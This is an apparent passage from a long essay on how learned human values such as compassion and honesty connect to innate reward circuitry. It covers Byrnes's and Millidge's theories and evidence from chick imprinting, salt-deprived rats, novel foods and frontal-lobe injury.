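Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, but not how genes influence values. The retina is also a poor comparison, because its cells sit in the same place and do the same job in everyone, while the neurons that represent death do not. Miller's better point is that researchers who call something "learned" tend to stop asking what it evolved to do. His example is jealousy, and a theory built on crude rewards still has to explain why jealousy takes the forms it does.

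Alice's upbringing gave her one set of values, but wider experience drew her towards another that suited her reward function better. If her case is typical, values that depend on upbringing alone may not last as a learner's experience widens.

### Detectors, predictors and a flag

Byrnes's proposed mechanism begins with innate detectors in the brainstem, like the one that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark blob. He thinks people have one for skittering spiders. It responds to simple shapes and movements, so a centipede can set it off and an odd-looking spider that sits still may not. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes suggests that these last detectors all turn on a single innate signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of one's own species.

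The flag described so far works only when somebody is there. It is extended by a set of small learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, that Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Each one receives a broad sample of what the cortex is representing and learns to predict one innate signal. When the spider detector fires, the predictor adjusts so that similar activity in the cortex will produce a stronger output next time. After enough encounters with spiders, it responds to cobwebs, the word "spider" and a certain corner of the basement.

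Genes therefore don't have to specify which neurons will represent spiders, because learning finds them. The genes only have to specify where the predictor's output goes, and that output can affect the reward circuitry much as the detector's firing would. Likewise, a predictor that has learned from faces and voices can turn on the flag when the manager merely thinks of her friend.

The flag doesn't indicate how the friend feels. For that, Byrnes relies on another predictor, which has learned from the manager's own life that her concept of distress goes with actual distress. Normally that concept follows the state of her own body. When the flag comes on, he suggests, her brain stops attending to her body for a fraction of a second, and the concept follows whatever she is thinking about, which is now a bereaved friend. The predictor responds to the concept as usual, so the reward circuitry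 receives a distress signal while the flag is on. This combination occurs when the distress is someone else's.

The manager's reaction to another person's distress then depends on an innate setting for friend or enemy. A friend's distress produces punishment, so she wants to relieve that distress, while an enemy's distress produces reward. The reaction is stronger the more important the other person seems to her.

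Byrnes is much more confident in some steps than others. He considers the detectors and predictors solid, feels "pretty good" about the switching of attention, and calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and at best oversimplified. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the flag is. The latest version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still describes the answer as a sketch. One reader doubted that "she is happy" and "I am happy" overlap enough in the brain for the scheme to work, and proposed an innate ability to read faces instead. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which counts against the reader's proposal but isn't evidence for Byrnes's scheme.

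If Byrnes is right, people feel concern only for others who turn the flag on, and knowing that somebody is a person may not be enough to do that. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he suggests that the flag can stay off when someone is paying attention to another person's deformities rather than their face, or when the other person seems like a kind of automaton. It can also turn on for a teddy bear, and someone can pity the bear without having any false beliefs about what is inside it.

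### What a newly hatched chick follows

Nobody has observed the flag directly, but in young birds we can see a crude innate cue select what an animal then learns in detail. Goslings will follow a conspicuous object that they see during a few hours on the day they hatch, usually their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple detector trains a predictor during those hours to respond to whatever is in view, and that the predictor then stops updating permanently and rewards the gosling for staying near that object.

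Experiments on domestic chicks support the idea of a crude cue. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks in darkness and gave each a single six-minute choice between two animations, each made of 13 points of light, at opposite ends of a runway. The chicks preferred points that moved like the joints of a walking hen to points that rotated as a rigid object or moved at random. But they showed no preference between the hen and a scrambled version, in which each point kept its own motion but was shifted to a different position. They also approached a walking cat as readily as the hen.

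Chicks' later learning is far more exact. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage. They could not do this if researchers had removed the IMM, a small forebrain region, before training. The innate preference for face-like objects survives damage to the IMM, according to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, and *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* also cites lesion experiments showing that innate preference and learning depend on different areas. The two systems work together, however. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks form stronger preferences for objects they were already inclined to approach.

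The learned attachment can also extend to things the bird has never seen. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape. When they later chose between two pairs of unfamiliar objects, they preferred the pair whose shapes matched. Ducklings that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred the mismatched one. A crude cue started the attachment, and the ducklings extended it to new objects using a relation they had learned. For Millidge's and Byrnes's accounts to work, roughly the same thing must happen with honesty.

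The anatomy fits Byrnes's sketch less well. He puts the detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. But *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes a study in which a marker of neural activity in the tectum did not differ significantly between chicks that preferred a model fowl and chicks that preferred a scrambled one. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the preference for certain kinds of motion to the lateral septum, which Byrnes lists among the likely sites of learned predictors. Neither finding refutes him, since one marker can miss a difference and the septum may receive signals from a detector elsewhere.

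Learning also doesn't stop as cleanly as Byrnes supposes. When McCabe's chicks met a new object the day after training, their preference for the first one weakened, though longer training gave some protection. These chicks may still have been young enough to imprint, and Byrnes says he hadn't read the imprinting literature deeply. A larger limitation is that the chicks chose between objects they could see, so the experiments don't test responses to someone out of sight, like the manager's friend in another country.

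### A spider out of sight

Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from desires, which he defines as learned concepts that came to seem good in themselves because they were active just before a reward. A desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, so he thinks resemblance alone can't sustain a value.

*Social drives 1* uses a big spider to illustrate the problem. The brainstem can detect a spider in plain view but not one that ran under the sofa a minute ago, although the hidden spider is no less dangerous. The manager's cortex represents the two situations in similar ways, so her dislike of the visible spider spreads to the hidden one, just as her admiration for carrying bags spread to donating a kidney. Byrnes argues that this kind of spread can wear off.

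A simplified version of the prediction-error rule shows how. It ignores later rewards and closes half the gap between the estimated value V and the reward r with each experience:

V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

Suppose the hidden spider starts with a value of −8 because it resembles a visible one. No innate detector responds to it, so r = 0. Its value is −8 + 0.5 × 8 = −4 after one experience, −2 after two, and −1 after three. The manager still knows that there is a spider under the sofa, but she has almost stopped minding.

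Byrnes describes this first kind of spread as generalization downstream of reward, because it happens in the value function, which the reward signal then corrects. Generalization upstream of reward happens in a predictor that feeds the reward function. Suppose the thought of a hidden spider makes the predictor trigger a punishment of −6. The value then goes from −8 to −7, −6.5 and −6.25 and settles near −6, so the same rule that erased her dislike in the first case now maintains it.

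Evidence pushes her belief about the spider towards the truth, whatever she would like to be true. If she lifts the sofa and finds the spider, she becomes more confident, and if she finds nothing, she becomes less so. The value, by contrast, moves towards r whether or not r is appropriate. If the predictor also triggered −6 for a ball of black fluff, she would come to dread the fluff just as much as the spider, even after she had correctly identified it.

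The spider example somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because hidden spiders sometimes come out again. If seeing a spider is worth −10 and one in ten hidden spiders reappears, the full rule, which takes later rewards into account, would keep the value of a hidden spider at about −1 without an upstream predictor. But the manager may never see her friend's grief, in which case ordinary value learning would let her concern fade to zero. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger for compassion at a distance than for spiders.

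### Why the predictor doesn't unlearn its response

The same difficulty seems to arise one step earlier, because the predictor also learns. If it outputs −6 at the thought of a spider and no spider appears, its output should drop to −3, then −1.5, and the punishment should fade with it.

Byrnes's answer is that the predictor produces output all the time but learns only some of the time. Its own rule can have the same form:

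P ← P + η(s − P)

P is the predictor's output, s is the innate signal it is learning to predict, and η is its learning rate. Byrnes proposes that η is above zero while the manager attends to what she sees and zero while she imagines or remembers a spider, so P stays at −6 however often she does so. This would also help keep her from learning to fear the wrong thing. If a spider appeared while she was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, she might otherwise come to fear Taylor Swift, but the detector pulls her attention to the spider before the predictor learns.

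The predictor is also protected when the reward circuitry uses the predictor's output as the correct answer, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". In this mode, s equals P, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change, whatever the learning rate.

The hidden spider is still hard for Byrnes to explain, because the manager isn't daydreaming. She is staring at the sofa and thinking about a spider while the detector registers nothing. If the predictor learns from this, her fear should fade. Byrnes could reply that attention shifts about ten times a second, and that the predictor learns when she is attending to the sofa but not when she is picturing the spider. He used this idea when a critic asked why seeing a spider in a dark corner wouldn't make someone afraid of everything else there, such as a person standing nearby. The critic then asked about a spider that lands on an exercise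 bike, and Byrnes accepted that exercise bikes would make the person very slightly nervous until she had seen enough harmless ones. But the reply requires the brain to switch learning on and off very precisely. Byrnes suggests several ways it might do this and says he doesn't know which is right.

If a learned value is protected from being unlearned, it is also harder to correct. Suppose the manager grew up among people who despised the next village, and she still feels a little disgust at the thought of anyone from there. She could read ten books about the village, and each could improve her world model, but the predictor would not learn from reading in the way it learns from meeting people. The books might still help by changing the concept of a villager that the predictor receives, but her feelings could change much less than her knowledge.

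This part of the theory is hard to test. One reader inferred that someone who saw no human faces for months, even in pictures, might lose the link and become a psychopath. Byrnes declined to predict this, because the relevant patterns in the cortex might drift much more slowly. Adults, after all, can still understand their memories from decades ago. His caution is reasonable, but it means the theory is consistent with a few months of isolation either damaging compassion or leaving it intact.

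The manager can also escape the bad feeling her friend's grief causes by thinking about something else. This brings relief, so she may learn to do it more often. She may also start to see her friend as unimportant, or persuade herself that he is coping well. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they enjoy imagining how compassionate they look, and that anxiety keeps pulling their attention back.

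In Byrnes's view, she can't simply decide to believe that her friend is happy. Prediction trains her world model, and her wishes can influence it only indirectly, through what she looks at and thinks about. The facts don't constrain her concern for her friend in this way.

### Where Byrnes and Millidge agree

Byrnes and Millidge discussed their differences in 2023, after Millidge published his essay on human values. Millidge thought the circuits that matter most were in the cortex, and called this perhaps his strongest disagreement with Byrnes. Byrnes replied that much depended on which kind of AI people built. He took Millidge to expect that larger language models, adjusted with human feedback, would lead all the way to human-level AI. If that were right, Byrnes said, he would agree with Millidge and probably stop studying the hypothalamus. But he expected progress from that approach to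 level off and researchers to turn to systems built around reinforcement learning, which would keep learning while in use, as people do.

Millidge wasn't sure that he and Byrnes were imagining different machines. He expected a large world model, probably with a language model at its centre, and reinforcement learning on top. Its abstract concepts would be easily accessible to both the part that acts and the part that judges. An engineer could find the concept of honesty in such a system much more easily than genes can specify where it is in a brain.

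Byrnes and Millidge agree on a good deal about people. Both think that people learn concepts such as honesty and can come to value them for their own sake. Byrnes used himself as an example, saying that social drives and circumstances had taught him to think well of acting with integrity, and that he now felt some pull towards it even when he was certain he wouldn't get caught. Both accept that gaining status is innately rewarding. They also think that a learned signal can feed back into reward, though Millidge has it running from the cortex to the regions that produce dopamine, and Byrnes from a predictor to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

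They differ over what keeps such a signal going. Millidge explains how praise and the associations of words could make honesty attractive, but not why the attraction would survive years in which honesty earned nothing. Byrnes faces the same question about integrity, since he holds that desires fade when they stop predicting reward. He answers that the reward never quite stops. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that people may imagine how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, each time getting a faint version of the pleasure of real approval.

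The figure is only a guess, but the idea would explain why the manager might return the envelope with nobody watching. She pictures an old boss she admires and feels a little of his approval. The idea would also mean that her honesty depends on whom she admires. If she came to admire colleagues who would laugh at her for returning the money, she could understand honesty as well as ever but feel less and less drawn to it.

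## Valuing something never tried: new foods and salt-deprived rats

Food is well suited to testing what happens when a learner has to value something that has never rewarded it, because an experimenter can control nearly everything a laboratory rat has tasted. That much control isn't possible with a value like honesty, which people hear about from childhood.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) compares two ways a learner can arrive at such a value. The learner can keep a running estimate of how well things have turned out before, as the prediction-error rule does. Researchers call this a cached or "model-free" value, because it needs no model of the world. Or the learner can use its world model to predict an option's outcome and value the option by what that outcome is worth, which gives a "model-based" value.

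Suppose a lever always appears just before a squirt of very salty water, which is worth −8 to a well-fed rat. After enough squirts, the lever's model-based and cached values are both −8. Then the rat runs short of salt, and the same squirt becomes worth +6. The model-based value can jump to +6 the next time the rat sees the lever, but the cached value stays at −8 until the rat tastes the salt again. If each taste closes half the gap to +6, the cached value rises to −1 and then to 2.5, so the rat needs two tastes before the lever attracts it.

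The model-based method seems better, but its world model predicts only that salt is coming. The +6 value must come from another source, and a rat that has never been short of salt has no memory of strong salt tasting good.

On Millidge's account, in which values consist mostly of learned weights on learned features, a learner should cope well with new combinations of familiar things but do worse when it needs a weight it has never had reason to learn. On Byrnes's account, innate circuits can supply the missing value if a learned predictor signals to them what is coming. Both men wrote after the main experiments, so neither was strictly making a prediction. Byrnes has been writing about the salt experiment since 2020, and now warns readers that his first attempt, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, contains "lots of mistakes and confusions". The experiment is therefore hardly an independent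 test of his theory.

### Tea jelly and beetroot custard

Researchers at University College London made 13 foods by pairing familiar ingredients that their 19 volunteers had never tasted together, including tea jelly, beetroot custard and pesto with chocolate spread. The volunteers could look at the foods but not smell or taste them. In a brain scanner, they chose between two of the foods at a time, then took part in an auction that measured how much they valued each one. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, tracked the value of the food they chose.

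Brain cells tend to respond less to something they have just responded to, and the researchers used this to find out where these values came from. Each volunteer learned abstract shapes that stood for two of the new foods and their ingredients, then imagined each food when its shape appeared. The medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus both responded less to tea jelly just after tea than just after avocado. This suggests that people imagined tea jelly partly with the cells that represent tea.

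The effect was strongest in the first of three rounds and weaker in a second group of volunteers, who had eaten one small sample of each new food beforehand. The difference between the groups was clear in the hippocampus but borderline in the medial prefrontal cortex. So people seem to assemble a new food from memories at first, then store the result once they have tasted the food or imagined it several times. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* also describes the experiment as one in which people simulate an experience they have never had.

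This fits Millidge's account well. The volunteers had learned long ago how much they valued tea and jelly, and could use those values to judge a dessert they had never eaten. They can't have just added up the values of the ingredients, since plenty of people like both pesto and chocolate spread but would refuse them together. The world model has to predict what the mixture will taste like before the learned values can apply to it.

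The experiment is better evidence that people can assign a value to a new food than that the value is accurate. Volunteers who had tasted the foods gave the ones in the imagining task about the same average value as volunteers who hadn't. But the groups were small, and the comparison doesn't show whether each person's guess would match their own valuation after eating.

*Chimpanzees Predict the Hedonic Outcome of Novel Taste Combinations* tested prediction more directly, by having apes and people choose between new mixtures. The task left little room for learning by trial and error, and both species could predict which mixture they would prefer. When two mixtures had similar values, the people often avoided the one with the ingredient they liked least. They may have overestimated how unpleasant it would be. However, the sample sizes were small, and the ingredient may really have tasted worse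 to them than to the apes.

### Faces, circles and money

People can also come to value something new just because it once appeared beside something else. Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, studied this in a three-stage experiment. Their 28 participants were in a brain scanner throughout, according to Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions*. Participants first saw pairs of pictures, each pairing a face, a scene or a body part with a circular image. Their task was to spot upside-down pictures, so they had no particular reason to learn the pairs.

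In the second stage they saw only the circles, and half of these brought them money. In the third, when they chose between two faces, for example, they tended to choose the one whose circle had paid, although neither face had ever brought them anything. Bownds (2012), in *Mechanism of unconscious internal bias in our choices*, notes that people do this without really knowing why.

In scans of people who later showed the preference, seeing a circle in the second stage reactivated the visual areas that respond to its partner, such as those for faces. This suggests that the hippocampus brought back the memory of the face while the money was arriving, and that some of the money's value spread to the face. The political slogan beside the children's hospital gained its value in a similar way, except that the hospital was already attractive when the pairing began. Such a preference is a reasonable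 inference only if the face still leads to the circle.

Rats can make a similar inference at the moment they need it. Experimenters played them one sound followed by another, and later followed the second sound with food. When the rats then heard the first sound, they went to the food cup. They did not if the experimenters silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, only during this final test. A value stored during training should have survived the silencing, so the rats were probably working out the first sound's value from what they knew about the sounds. Dayan and Berridge include this region among those that support model-based values.

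Money and food were already valuable in these experiments, and learning transferred their value to something else. Salt is a harder test because the rats had learned the wrong value for it.

### A lever that rats had learned to hate

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats that had never been seriously short of salt. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The lever only signalled that the squirt was coming. A second lever, with its own sound, signalled sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

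The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 squirts, Robinson and Berridge injected them with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they showed the rats the salt lever again, without any salt.

The rats went to the lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Most of them also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when something tastes good. They did not get the salt itself until later that day, when they showed signs of pleasure about 40 times as often as before.

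Five days later, once the rats' salt levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever. They had last tasted the 9 per cent solution on the day of the test and had enjoyed it, so a cached value should have stayed high. This part of the result is less clean than the first, because the rats could drink a weaker salt solution in their cages and may have noticed that they wanted less and less of it.

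The rats knew that the lever signaled salt both before and after the injections. The injections changed how much salt was worth to them, and none of their own experience could have supplied the new value. In terms of w · φ(x), the features stayed the same while the weight on saltiness changed sign overnight, without any prediction errors.

An earlier formula shows why the rats also needed their knowledge. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe the pull of a learned cue as its learned value adjusted by the present state of the body. Leaving out later rewards, one version is

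pull = r + log κ

Here r is the value learned in the past and κ (kappa) is the bodily state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value does not change. If log κ rises to 14, the value of a salt lever moves from −8 to +6, as required. But the value of the lever that signalled nothing would also rise, from 0 to 14, and the rats continued to ignore that lever. κ can therefore only apply to cues for salt, so the rat's brain must have recorded what the lever led to as well as how bad it was. Dayan and Berridge accept that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

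### Where the new value came from

Dopamine neurons, at least, respond to the body's need for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that their activity fell below its usual level when rats with normal salt levels tasted salt. In salt-deprived rats, it rose sharply, and by more than it had for sugar.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* suggests that a simple innate rule could account for this. Its model is an ordinary learning program that also measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In the simplest version, reward is how much that distance shrinks. If a rat is 10 units short of salt and a squirt supplies 3, the distance falls from 10 to 7 and the reward is +3. If the rat already has the right amount, the same squirt raises the distance from 0 to 3 and the reward is −3. The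 rule is the same in both cases, and it gives the right answer the first time the rat runs short of salt.

That explains the value of salt on the tongue but not the value of a lever that isn't salty. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor responded to the lever with much the same signal on both days, roughly "salt is about to arrive". He thinks an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem received this signal and responded differently once the body needed salt, so the cortical learner didn't need any information about salt deficiency.

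Dayan and Berridge call the rats' evaluation model-based because it depended on knowing which taste was coming. Byrnes dislikes the term here because it covers both a world model that the cortex has learned and a rule that the genes have built in. A 1982 experiment that Dayan and Berridge cite supports him. Rats in that experiment still revalued what they had learned about salt after their neocortex, which is most of the cortex, had been removed. The rats that listened to sounds couldn't infer the value of the first sound with even one part of the cortex disabled. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but they suggest that the brain has at least two ways of valuing something new, and that the one for salt can work without much of a world model.

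Robinson and Berridge also measured a marker of recent nerve activity in 21 other rats. Seeing the lever while craving salt raised the marker by up to 1,700 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and craving alone had a smaller effect. Dayan and Berridge list the orbitofrontal cortex among the regions that became much more active, but the increase there was not statistically significant with so few animals.

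Byrnes mentions another possible explanation. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of salt as they grew up, and their feed must have tasted a little salty. They could have learned from this that salt is good when they lack it, and generalized this to a much saltier solution. The result would then be an example of learned values generalizing well. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely, given other experiments, but says it is worth checking.

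If the main explanation is right, the link between concepts and reward circuits worked correctly on the first attempt in a bodily state that was new to these rats, even though what they had learned about the value of salt would have misled them. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the link is simply fragile.

Salt deprivation was new to these rats, but wild animals often run short of salt, and evolution has had a very long time to build a response. Robinson and Berridge mention elephants in Kenya that chew salty rocks in a volcanic cave and reportedly find them again by following the smell of the volcano's smoke. The innate circuit was therefore operating in conditions much like those in which it evolved. It also responds to its signals whether or not they are appropriate. Zhang and colleagues used amphetamine to strengthen the pull of a cue for sugar, although the drug had not made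 sugar any more useful to the animal. Robinson and Berridge suggest that addictive drugs act on the same circuits, and that people could come to crave a drug even when they know taking it is unpleasant.

### Rats that had to taste first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine got a result that seems to contradict the salt experiment. As Byrnes describes it, they put hungry rats in a cage where pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. They then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when the animals were thirsty and no longer hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although a thirsty rat that used what it knew should have preferred the lever.

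Other rats had earlier sessions in which they occasionally received pellets and sugar water without any lever or chain. Those that were hungry during these sessions later behaved like the first group, but those that were thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, and could apply this to a lever they had previously pressed only when hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

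Dayan and Berridge describe a similar result from 1952. Rats that had learned a maze while thirsty kept going to the water when they were hungry, instead of to the food. They began going to the food only after they had eaten it there while hungry.

In these cases the animals had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it. A thirsty rat's cortex could predict sugar water, and its innate circuits would reward it for drinking. Byrnes argues that the rat failed to connect the two because the prediction never reached those circuits. Among the food experiments, this is the best evidence for the view that the weak point is the link between prediction and value.

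Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggested another explanation, that rats can work out the new value but are unsure of it because the bodily state is unfamiliar. They follow the older habit because they are more certain of it. On this view, tasting the drink while thirsty makes the rat more confident of a value it could already estimate. Dayan and Berridge regard the question as open. If the same explanation holds for people, someone who lacks confidence in a new value might gain it by thinking things over, whereas if the problem is that predictions don't reach the reward circuits, a person could think for a long time without caring more.

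Learned values did generalize a little. When two other researchers repeated the experiment with weaker sugar water, the thirsty rats preferred the lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine found the same, and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. Millidge's mechanism would explain this well. Stronger sugar water was apparently too different from plain water for the learned value to extend to it.

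### The lever and the flap

To get food, Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to operate a lever or chain, then walk to a tray and push open its flap. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but didn't open the flap. Rats trained while full were slow to press the lever when hungry, but opened the flap often. The same animal could therefore have an up-to-date value for the last step and an out-of-date value for the step before it.

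The smell of food behind the flap might have explained this, but a more careful experiment in 1995 confirmed that bodily needs affect actions close to the outcome more directly than earlier ones. Byrnes suggests that the predictors for bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick, respond strongly only when the event seems imminent. The general estimate of how good a plan is covers events much further ahead, but it has to be learned from experience. In the salt experiment the squirt came the instant the lever withdrew, whereas in the sugar-water experiment the rat had to press, walk and push before it could drink.

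Dickinson recalled eating watermelon one afternoon on holiday in Sicily, then drinking too much wine that evening and being sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece of the fruit in his mouth. Byrnes thinks that the idea of watermelon still had its old value while the fruit was distant, and that the predictor for nausea responded only close up.

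In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. Once Dickinson had gagged, even the distant idea of watermelon would probably have made him feel sick, so in people some bodily predictions must be able to respond to more distant ideas. This matters a good deal for his theory of compassion, which requires the manager to feel something at the thought of a friend in another country.

A need for salt doesn't always make rats favor the action that earlier produced it. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, a lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For others, it was the reverse. When the experimenters gave them a salt appetite, rats pressed more if they had tasted more salt water in that cage. But those whose lever had led to salt pressed it no more than those whose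 lever had led to plain water. The salt appetite seems to have made the rats more inclined to act in general, without connecting salt to pressing the lever.

Robinson and Berridge stress another difference that could matter. Their rats had a distinctive cue to approach, whereas rats in the other experiments had to choose an action. Blocking dopamine also affects the two kinds of learning differently. It makes a cue less attractive, but rats can still learn what sugar water is worth when they are thirsty. This suggests separate mechanisms but doesn't favor any particular account of them.

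### From salt to honesty

Salt is a nearly ideal case for an innate circuit. The tongue detects it, the body can measure how much salt it has, and the right response is the same in every generation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food known to switch between punishment and reward in this way. Temperature comes close, since *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that warmth is pleasant to someone who is cold and coolness to someone who is hot. Honesty differs from both because the body has no receptor for it and no organ that measures a shortage of it.

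Some of the same brain processes seem to serve both food choices and social life. Krajbich, Hare and colleagues (2015), in *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions*, fitted a mathematical model to people's choices between foods, and it also predicted their choices about sharing with others. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2020) found that, after a single encounter, the hippocampus helps people seek out someone who was generous to them and avoid someone who was selfish. These results make it more plausible that people extend social values much as they extend values for food. But a shared way of comparing options doesn't explain why people value generosity, and the people in the second experiment had experienced the generosity themselves.

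The purchasing manager can evaluate a new combination of familiar moral concepts, as the volunteers did with tea and jelly. If she has learned to admire courage and dislike cruelty, she can form a view of a soldier who bravely carries out a cruel order, even if she has never heard of such a case. As with the foods, this works only if she already cares about courage and cruelty.

Incentive learning may also occur in moral life. Someone may know for years that people in hospital like visitors, yet seldom visit anyone. Then she spends a week in hospital herself, and afterwards she visits whenever a colleague is ill. She has learned hardly any new facts, but what she already knew now motivates her. If moral concern often works like this, people will tend to undervalue kinds of suffering they have never experienced, however well they understand them.

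Distance from the outcome is probably a bigger obstacle in morality than in experiments with rats. Dayan and Berridge note that cues paired directly with food tend to lose their appeal as soon as the food becomes worthless, while cues that an animal knows only through other cues often keep it. They suggest that long practice can also lead an animal to expect something like "tasty food" rather than one particular food, so that new information about that food no longer affects its behaviour. The manager might likewise keep up a monthly donation after reading that the charity wastes its money, because to her the payment has come to mean "doing good".

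## Knowing what is right without being moved by it: brain injury and psychopathy

The thirsty rats had learned that the lever produced a drink, but they ignored it. Some people with injuries to one part of the frontal lobes, and some with psychopathy, seem to be in a similar position with morality. They can say what honesty requires about as well as anyone, but this knowledge has little influence on what they do. If their concept of honesty is intact, a value concept can survive the loss of its grounding, which would support the view that grounding is the weak point.

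### A patient who could still solve social problems

A patient known as E.V.R. had a successful career and a happy marriage until he developed a tumour above his eye sockets. After surgery he had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. He then divorced twice and went bankrupt in business ventures that were plainly going to fail. The neurologist Antonio Damasio introduced the term "acquired sociopathy" for cases like his.

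In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*, Saver and Damasio (1991) tested what E.V.R. still knew about social life. In such tests, a person suggests ways to resolve a conflict between people, or says what someone facing a moral dilemma should do and why. E.V.R. could still recall his social knowledge and reason with it, although he managed his own life badly.

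Damasio's explanation is that thinking about a choice normally revives some of the bodily feeling that followed similar past choices. His group tested this with a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid those decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand. On this account, they can still predict what a choice will lead to, but their value function no longer signals in time how bad that would be.

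But their knowledge isn't wholly intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients with damage in this region were worse than healthy volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expressions, while nine patients with damage higher up and to the side were not. Someone who can't see that a colleague is hurt may behave callously without being indifferent. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* lists several other explanations, including trouble adjusting when rewards change and working out what other people are thinking.

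### Six patients and fifty scenarios

E.V.R. was only one patient. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six people with ventromedial damage acquired as adults with 12 healthy people and 12 people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. The six had IQs from 84 to 143. A clinician who didn't know the study's hypotheses judged that five of them had severe deficits in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth had milder ones.

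Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do a certain thing in each. The groups gave similar answers to the 18 scenarios that had nothing to do with morality and to the 11 in which the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 involved more direct harm. In eight of these, there was little reason to do the act, such as abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected all eight, as almost everybody did.

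In the remaining 13, the harm would serve a greater good, as when a parent smothers a baby to save a group of people. Here the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other injuries. If a healthy person had a 20 per cent chance of saying yes to one, odds 4.7 times as high would give a patient a 54 per cent chance.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, which they still knew. One rule forbids harming people and another favours saving as many as possible. When only the first applies, following it leads to the answer most people give. When the two conflict, most people are too horrified to smother the baby, but someone who feels little horror may choose whichever option saves more lives. If so, the patients had kept the rules but had partly lost the sense of how much each one matters.

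The result has held up fairly well. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites ten studies, including this one, that found the same shift in people with ventromedial damage, other frontal injuries or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes. In one of them, patients also had weaker skin responses than usual when they faced dilemmas about harming someone directly.

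Damage to the hippocampus can push people the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses were stronger. That fits the idea that feeling weighs against the sacrifice. But since the hippocampus is mainly known for memory, the result also means that an unusual moral judgement isn't enough to identify which part of the brain has failed.

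### Which part did the injury remove?

In these patients, the injury may have cut the link Byrnes describes between learned concepts and fixed reward circuitry. Koenigs and colleagues note that the ventromedial region sends signals to parts of the brainstem and forebrain that produce the bodily side of emotion. The patients can also still get angry. In another experiment, people with this damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, apparently because they had trouble controlling their frustration. So at least some of their innate reactions still work when someone provokes them directly, even though imagining harm to a stranger affects them less than it should.

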